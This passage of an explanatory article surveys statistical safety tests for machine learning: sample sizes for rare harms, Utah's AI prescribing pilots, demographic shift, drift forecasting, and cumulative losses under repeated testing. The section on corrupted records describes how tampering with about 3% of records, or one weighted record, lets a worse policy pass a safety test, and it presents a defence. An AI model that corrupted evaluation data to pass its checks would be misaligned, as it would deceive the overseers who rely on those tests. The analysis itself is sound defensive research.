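| PPO, no constraint | 69.4%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 1.00 |
| CPO, counting exceedances | 3.0%; 203 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 0.96 |
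| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8%; 123 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%; 81 | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Canary was the only method whose average was below 2% on all three tasks, but it earned about 6% of the unconstrained reward on the first two. On the hazard task, the CVaR method met the limit in as many runs as Canary (87%) and seems to have earned more reward. Canary never satisfied its own stricter condition on the ant and hazard tasks, but most of those runs still stayed below 2% because Cantelli's inequality gives a loose bound.

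That room was necessary because a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation would have put the ant's chance of exceeding the limit at around one in a billion, and the actual chance was about two million times higher. The t-test in quasi-Seldonian algorithms makes a milder assumption, since averages of many cases are usually much closer to normal than the cases themselves.

### How rare a harm testing can rule out

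A user can write down any limit, but data can support only some of them. The roughly 3,000 collision-free trips for a limit of one in 1,000 follow a general rule. For 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, the number of trials without a failure has to be

n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p.

Demonstrating a limit of one collision in a million trips takes 3 million trips without a collision, and one in a billion takes 3 billion. For a limit of one in 1,000, a single collision during the trials raises the requirement from 3,000 trips to about 4,700. The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 trips along the same empty aisle at night would not be enough.

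A robot's true collision rate must be far below the limit for the robot to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, it would complete 3,000 trips without a collision only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies committee report, describes a large gap between the error rates accepted in machine learning research and those some industries expect. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, researchers regard an error rate of 5% as excellent. Methods for developing safety-critical software allow critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

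The two figures measure slightly different things. The 5% is per photograph, while safety standards often count dangerous failures per hour of operation, and a mislabelled photograph need not cause an accident. But the comparison shows why testing cannot be enough. A single machine would have to run for about 340,000 years without a dangerous failure to support a limit of one in a billion hours.

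Few applications need to be that safe. Safety engineers work with "tolerable risk", the level that society accepts in a given context. Risk here combines the frequency and severity of harm. Standards sort systems into four integrity levels. Traffic lights may need only the lowest, while an aircraft's electronic flight controls need the highest. Calculation alone does not determine what society tolerates. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year but only tens in commercial aviation.

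### What engineers use besides testing

Safety engineers begin by listing what could go wrong and adding a safeguard for each hazard. They often use redundancy, such as a laser scanner alongside a camera. If each misses a person one time in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. Confirming each device's miss rate takes only a few thousand trials, whereas testing the pair directly would take 3 million. But the errors may not be independent. If dust blinds both devices one time in 10,000, the pair misses people about 100 times as often as calculated. Showing by tests alone that such shared failures happen less than one time in a million would again take 3 million trials.

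Another safeguard is to restrict the conditions in which the system may operate, for example by limiting a self-driving car to motorways in daylight and good weather. The National Academies point out that the car then needs a way to detect when it has left these conditions, and if that detector is itself a learned model, it will make mistakes too. The same applies to detecting unfamiliar objects. Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, therefore wants systems to detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup. For instance, a car whose model is uncertain should slow down and take more pictures.

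Handing difficult cases to a person is a similar idea, but a model's confidence does not always indicate which cases are difficult. Varshney warns that where training data are sparse, a case can lie far from the model's decision boundary, and so appear certain, only because of how the model generalizes. He recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features, however confident the model is.

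Mathematical verification can in principle cover every input, as the shield for the water tank did for every flow rate in its model. The National Academies judge current methods for neural networks to be orders of magnitude behind the models used for perception. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) instead calls for stress tests that search for failures. These tests can find a dangerous situation much faster than random trials, but they cannot show how often it occurs, because the testers did not choose the situations at random.

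Engineers present the evidence for all these safeguards in a safety case. A test with a stated confidence, such as a Seldonian safety test, could supply one piece of that evidence. The rest of the safety case has to cover what the test leaves out, including whether it used the right measure.

### Limits that authorities accept

In final guidance from December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends how a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device whose model will change after authorisation. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It also contains acceptance criteria, the results an updated model must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application, provided that each update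 meets the criteria.

For a model that finds tumours on scans, one criterion might be 95% confidence that an updated version finds at least 90% of tumours. Finding 94 out of 100 would not be enough, because a model with a true rate of 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. Finding 282 out of 300 would be enough, although the proportion is the same. If an update fails, the old version stays in use, which is much like returning No Solution Found. The manufacturer proposes the criterion and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

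Even a sensible criterion can miss a harmful change. If an updated model detects more large, slow-growing tumours but fewer small, aggressive ones, the overall detection rate may stay the same although patients are worse off. A separate criterion for aggressive tumours would prevent this, but it would need enough scans that show them.

Utah has relied more on restricting what the AI can do. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the software serves only adults, does not treat severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. Varshney calls this approach inherently safe design, in which engineers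 remove a hazard instead of trying to control it, as when they build an airship without hydrogen. Limiting the software to topical treatments removes the risk that it will prescribe a dangerous dose of pills, however badly it has learned.

In the first stage, a physician approves each prescription for 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the software prescribes on its own for 500 patients and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm is below about 3%. If none of the 500 does, the bound is 0.6%. These bounds may be adequate for skin creams, whose side effects a doctor can usually notice and reverse, but they would be far too weak for insulin, where a review the next day might come too late.

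Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is easy to measure, but it doesn't measure harm. At a rate of 96%, clinicians would disagree with the software on 20 of 500 patients, and those disagreements might be over equally good creams or over a rash that was not acne. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, also asks whether federal law treats the software as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, a requirement that a state cannot waive.

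### Who should choose

The people involved often want different things. In Varshney's loan example, an applicant wants approval whatever her chances of repaying, the lender wants to approve only people who are likely to repay, and society wants fair treatment of different groups. The usual loss function reflects the lender's view. The National Academies call for a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public about tolerable risk. They add that tolerating too much risk harms safety and tolerating too little harms innovation.

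An earlier pilot in Utah shows the risk of starting such a dialogue late. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It urged the state to shut the pilot down, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. Officials replied that they consult practising specialists about every health care proposal. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) described its task as judging whether a company can use AI "safely enough" to merit temporary relief from the rules. Nolla Health worked with the state's medical board before its launch.

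Companies can propose measures because they know their systems, but they have an interest in a measure on which those systems do well. It makes more sense for people who understand the harm, and people who may suffer it, to choose the measure and the limit. Statisticians can then work out how much data a test needs. Liability gives a company some reason to care about harms that the measure leaves out. For example, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health's terms of service from excluding liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output.

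A constraint on a badly chosen measure does not prevent the harms that the measure leaves out, which is why critics say that constraints only move the specification problem. In the insulin experiment, a limit on low blood sugar allowed slightly more high blood sugar. Even a small change in a formula can allow harm. Varshney's 2016 paper adapts the four-fifths rule from employment law by setting a *minimum* of 4/5 on the ratio of the protected group's risk of harm to other people's. As written, this would allow the protected group to face ten times the risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh replaced it with a maximum of 5/4.

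The original rule and the corrected one can still give different results, depending on whether approvals or rejections are counted. If a bank approves 90% of one group and 80% of a protected group, the ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the bank rejects 10% of the first group and 20% of the protected group, so if rejection is the harm, the ratio is 2, well above the limit of 5/4.

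JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI* lists patient satisfaction and the time to renewal among the measures that Utah required for prescription renewals. Software that immediately renewed everything might do well on both. A comparison with clinicians' decisions, graded by the risk to the patient, is a better check. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that incidents so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians were to review the software's decisions for the first 250 patients before the decisions took effect, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If the software put one patient in 1,000 in serious danger, there would be a 29% chance of no such case among those 1,250.

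## When data change, are tampered with or are reused

Physicians' reviews of Utah's first 1,250 prescription renewals are evidence about later patients only if those patients resemble the first ones. The guarantees in the earlier sections depend on a similar condition. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, assume that users' prompts come from the same fixed distribution as the test prompts. *Conformal Policy Control* corrects for the shift that a new policy causes, but still assumes that the environment stays the same. A test can also mislead if some of its records are wrong, or if a company runs it so often that an unsafe model eventually passes by luck.

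### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a hospital accepts wrong answers from its model on at most 5% of scans. The model is wrong on 2% of scans from patients under 60 and on 12% from older patients. Of the 2,000 test scans, 400 come from older patients, so there are 32 + 48 = 80 errors. That is a rate of 4%, with a 95% upper bound of 4.7%, and the model passes. Then a nearby clinic closes, and the share of older patients doubles to 40%. The error rate is now

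0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%.

The model and its accuracy in each group have not changed. The test was correct for the old mix, and more scans from that mix would only have made the hospital more confident. The model breaks its limit once older patients make up more than 30% of the total.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms designed for this problem. The user names the groups whose shares may change and gives either the new shares or a range for each. The safety test then computes its upper bound for the least favourable mix within those ranges. If the hospital expects older patients to make up between 10% and 40% of the total, the estimate for this model is 6%, and the algorithm returns No Solution Found. A model that was wrong on 4% of scans in both groups would make as many errors as this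 one on the old mix, but its upper bound at the least favourable mix would be about 4.8%, so it would pass.

Shifty enforces limits on unfairness, which a shift affects in less obvious ways. Suppose the hospital limits the gap between the error rates for men and women. Treating more women does not change the gap, because each rate is an average within one sex. But if the women's average age rises and the men's does not, the women's error rate rises and the gap changes.

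The guarantee holds only if the true shares stay within the user's ranges and the cases within each group stay the same. If the clinic's older patients are sicker than the hospital's, the model may be wrong on 20% of their scans, and the guarantee no longer applies. The user could choose very wide ranges to be safe, but that makes the test much stricter. If the ranges allow any mix, every group has to meet the limit on its own.

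Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on university entrance exams and later grades. Its models stayed fair after a shift, unlike those of existing methods. *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, an attempt by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues to reproduce the experiments, summarises a further claim that the guarantee does not reduce performance when there is enough training data. The amount needed may be large. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulates such shifts on existing data sets, and Shifty returned No Solution Found in up to five of ten runs at a given setting. The comparison excluded those runs, so its results for Shifty cover only cases in which the data supported a model.

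*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) uses data from US states and suggests that population changes between 2014 and 2018 may make a classifier trained on the 2014 data less fair.

### Forecasting gradual drift

Performance can also change within every group, for instance as a robot's motors wear out or a patient's body responds differently to insulin. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) extends high-confidence policy improvement to such cases by estimating how a new policy will perform in the future instead of how it would have performed on average in the past.

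Suppose the old policy has earned a steady 0.5 per day for 100 days. The importance sampling estimate for a new policy starts at 0.8 per day and falls linearly to 0.4 over the same period. The average is 0.6, so an ordinary test with enough data would approve the new policy, even though its estimated earnings have been below the old policy's since day 75 and are still falling.

The algorithm of Chandak and colleagues, SPIN, fits a curve to the estimates for each policy and extends it to a future date. The curve has the form

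performance on day i = w₁φ₁(i) + w₂φ₂(i) + … + random noise,

where the φs are fixed shapes, such as waves of different lengths, and regression finds the weights w. To see how uncertain the forecast is, SPIN uses a technique called the wild bootstrap. It takes the gap between each estimate and the curve, flips the sign of each gap at random, adds the gaps back to the curve and fits a new one. Many repetitions give a range of forecasts. SPIN adopts the new policy only if the lower bound of its forecast is above the upper bound for the old policy. Each bound gets half of the failure probability.

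The method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the policy's own actions do not cause the change. A slowly changing environment is not enough. Chandak and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities from each state change by at most ε_P in total between episodes, and the average rewards by at most ε_R, a policy's return can change by up to

γRε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ),

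where R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, R = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and no change in the rewards, this comes to 9.9 per episode, although the return always lies between −100 and 100. They also construct a case in which the change is as large as the formula allows. They therefore assume directly that performance follows a smooth curve, which rules out sudden events such as damage to a robot. Even then, the confidence level is exact only in the limit of infinitely many episodes.

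They tested SPIN on a simulated shop whose customer's interests change with the seasons. The user accepted a 5% chance of adopting a worse policy. The table gives the actual rates:

| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

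The ordinary test did worst when change was slow. Fast change makes the records more variable, which widens the confidence intervals, so the test approves fewer new policies. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow, so the test approves, with high confidence, policies that are about to get worse. A hospital that dismisses drift because it is slow may therefore be at greater risk than one whose data change quickly.

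SPIN's failure rate was slightly over 5% at the two higher speeds. Its bootstrap is only approximate with limited data, and SPIN reuses test records from one update to the next. When customers' interests changed, SPIN also improved on the old policy by more than the ordinary test did (0.18 to 0.28, against 0.07 to 0.12). When their interests stayed the same, the ordinary test gained more (0.85 against 0.62). In a second experiment, with a simulated diabetes patient, SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5% even though performance did not exactly follow the assumed kind of curve.

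### Agents that keep learning

SPIN replaces one policy with another from time to time. Other researchers study agents that learn continuously while conditions change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, sorts the methods by how they adapt:

- Passive methods keep the agent in conditions it already knows.
- Reactive methods, among which the survey counts SPIN, update the policy as new data come in.
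- Quick methods infer which set of conditions the agent is in and choose a policy to match.
- Proactive methods also predict which conditions will come next.

If part of the warehouse floor gets wet, a passive robot stays on the dry part. This works until the whole floor is wet, and Tomashevskiy warns that even a slow change can eventually affect everything the agent has learned. The other methods let the robot drive on the wet part, but it may hit someone before it adjusts. Tomashevskiy therefore wants limits on both adjustment time and harm.

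The survey criticises SPIN for treating any improvement in performance as safe, the same objection that led to Seldonian algorithms, and for relying on linear regression. The second criticism is only partly fair, because linear regression can fit a weighted sum of waves, which can follow a seasonal pattern that a straight line cannot.

A limit can become outdated. In Tomashevskiy's example, engineers set a self-driving car's top speed at 40 miles per hour after tests in one environment. That may be dangerously slow on a highway and too fast off-road or in snow. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) proposes LILAC+, which adjusts its constraints to the conditions it infers and predicts, and also constrains how fast the agent adapts. But a wrong inference can loosen the limit. If the system infers that a snowy road is dry, it would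 let the car drive too fast.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested how existing algorithms handle abrupt changes. In one task, a simulated cheetah has to run without exceeding about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps it loses a leg or gets one back. "Forgetting" measures how much worse it does when earlier conditions return:

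| Method | Reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that staying safe and remembering are fundamentally in tension. The results for CPO fit that conclusion, but the PID method forgot no more than unconstrained PPO. On a similar task with an ant, two methods with multipliers forgot almost nothing. The tension may therefore depend more on the algorithm than Coursey and colleagues suggest.

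Safe EWC, their own method, discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most under earlier conditions, and subtracts a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost from the reward. It did well with the cheetah. But when a robot arm had to push objects without tipping over a coffee mug, it completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with 89% for PPO and 85% for CPO. The fixed penalty may be the reason, since the cost in that task is the mug's tilt in degrees and can be very large. The experiments were easier than real use because the agents were told when conditions had changed.

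### Corrupted records

All these methods assume the records are accurate. Real records contain mistakes, such as when a sensor fails or software misreads a doctor's handwritten notes. Somebody may also tamper with them. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied how much corruption a safety test can withstand in the worst case. The tests they studied use importance sampling to check that a new policy is at least as good as the old one.

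Corrupting about 3% of the records was enough for a worse policy to pass the safety test in a small grid task and a diabetes simulator. With weighted importance sampling, a variant that is usually more accurate, one corrupt record among 1,500 good ones was enough. Random mistakes would usually do less damage than these worst cases, but a 95% confidence level protects against neither.

Importance sampling is fragile because one record can count as much as thousands of others. Ozisik and Thomas propose a defence called Panacea, which caps every weight at some value c. The user specifies the largest number of corrupt records, k, and the largest acceptable distortion of the result, ω. For ordinary importance sampling with n good records and returns between 0 and 1, the cap is

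c = ω / [ k/(n + k) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))) ].

The two square roots almost cancel, so c is roughly the acceptable distortion divided by the share of corrupt records. With n = 1,500, k = 15, δ = 0.05 and ω = 0.05, c is about 5. Raising k to 150 lowers c to about 0.5, so a record that would normally count once counts as half a record. To be protected, the user must also require the new policy to beat the old one by at least ω. Both steps make it harder for good policies to pass.

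Ozisik and Thomas found that with ordinary importance sampling and ω = 0.1, the worse policy never passed the test, even with about 150 corrupt records. With weighted importance sampling and ω = 0.01, it took 65 corrupt records instead of one to defeat the test in the diabetes simulator. Looser values of ω gave less protection, and sometimes none.

The guarantee depends on k, which the user has to estimate. For accidental mistakes, the known error rate of the software that reads the notes may be a reasonable guide. Estimating how many records an attacker has changed is much harder.

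### Testing again and again

Even with accurate records and stable conditions, repeated testing can allow an unsafe model to pass. Suppose a company retrains its warehouse robot every month and tests each version on new trips, with δ = 0.05. If the first 20 versions all exceed the collision limit and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%, as in the earlier example of twenty unsafe models.

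Testing each version at 0.05/20 = 0.0025 restores the guarantee, as in the insulin experiment, but requires more data. Supporting a limit of one collision per 1,000 trips then takes about 6,000 collision-free trips per version instead of 3,000. A t-test with the same margin needs nearly three times as many cases.

Dividing δ is not enough if the company reuses the same trips and its engineers learn from each result, because later versions then depend on the test data and selection is no longer separate from testing. Collecting new data for every test would solve this but may be too expensive, so Chandak and colleagues reuse test data in SPIN and accept some error.

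Hamm and Zhang offer a compromise for systems that revise their own prompts. The part that proposes revisions learns only whether the test accepted each one, and never sees the test items or the scores. If it makes T proposals and the test accepts at most k of them, there are at most (T + 1)ᵏ possible histories of acceptance, so the error bound has to cover only that many possibilities. With K categories of task, m prompts in each comparison and n test items per category, every estimate is then within

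ε = √( [k·ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)] / (2n) )

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With six categories, two prompts per comparison, 50 proposals, at most five acceptances, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, one reusable set needs about 6,000 items per category. Drawing new items for each proposal would require about 2,000 each time, or 100,000 in all.

A small test set can be unreliable even when its items are hidden from the model being used to improve the score. In one experiment, a language model proposed 100 revisions of a prompt, and a rule kept those that scored better on ten items per category. The test set overstated the final improvement by 0.068 when the model could see these items, and by 0.046 when it couldn't, because the rule had still chosen among many prompts using so few items. With 40 items per category, the overstatement was about 0.01 in both cases.

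### Small losses that add up

A company can also end up with a much worse model even if every test is correct. This can happen when there are several objectives and each new model only has to be about as good as the one before it. Some tolerance is hard to avoid because no finite test can show that two models are exactly equal.

Suppose a system has two tasks and solves 60% of each. A new version may lose up to 5 percentage points on either task, as long as the average rises. Each update adds 7 points to the first task and takes 5 from the second:

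| Updates | First task | Second task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 74% | 50% | 62% |
| 3 | 81% | 45% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 35% | 65% |

Every update is acceptable compared with its predecessor, yet the score on the second task falls by 25 points. This could not happen if the system had only one score and every update had to raise it by more than the measurement error. With several scores, the average can keep rising while one of them falls.

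TAME, the framework of Hamm and Zhang, prevents this by comparing every version with the original one. The first update in the table still passes, but the second fails, because it would leave the second task 10 points below its starting level. If η is the tolerance and every estimate is within ε of the true value, the true loss in any category is at most

η + 2ε,

with one ε for the error in the original score and one for the error in the new score. The bound is the same after five updates or 500. A user who also wants to protect later gains can compare each version with the best level reached so far. Otherwise, a task that has improved from 60% to 90% could fall all the way back to about 55%.

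Hamm and Zhang simulated systems that had six categories and went through 300 proposed edits each. They first used small samples of 100 items per category, as is common in practice. When the objectives conflicted strongly and each version only had to match its predecessor, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs. When each version had to match the original instead, this happened in fewer than 1% of runs. Comparing with the original also blocked some useful edits. Under the same conflict, the final average was 13 to 20 points lower than with a rule that accepted any improvement in the average.

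They then enforced the conditions of their theorems exactly. None of the 608,743 accepted edits lowered the true average, but comparing only with the predecessor still let one category fall by 50 points. Meeting these conditions takes a lot of data. With 100 items per category, the system accepted one edit in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items and moderate conflict, comparing with the fixed reference achieved 86% of the improvement possible with perfect measurement.

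The evidence from real language models is weaker. In a separate experiment, a language model proposed 50 revisions of a prompt in each run. No category fell by more than 20 points in the 15 runs that compared each prompt with its predecessor, but the system accepted only about four edits per run, too few for small losses to add up. With the fixed reference, the average improved less, by 37 points compared with 44 when the system accepted any edit that raised the average.

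A fixed reference protects only what the company measures. Hamm and Zhang point out that if a system has several safeguards against the same failure, an edit that removes one of them may not change any score. Their guarantee also assumes that the evaluation method stays the same. If the tasks become harder over time, an old score of 60% is no longer a fair comparison, and the company should retest the original version on the new tasks.
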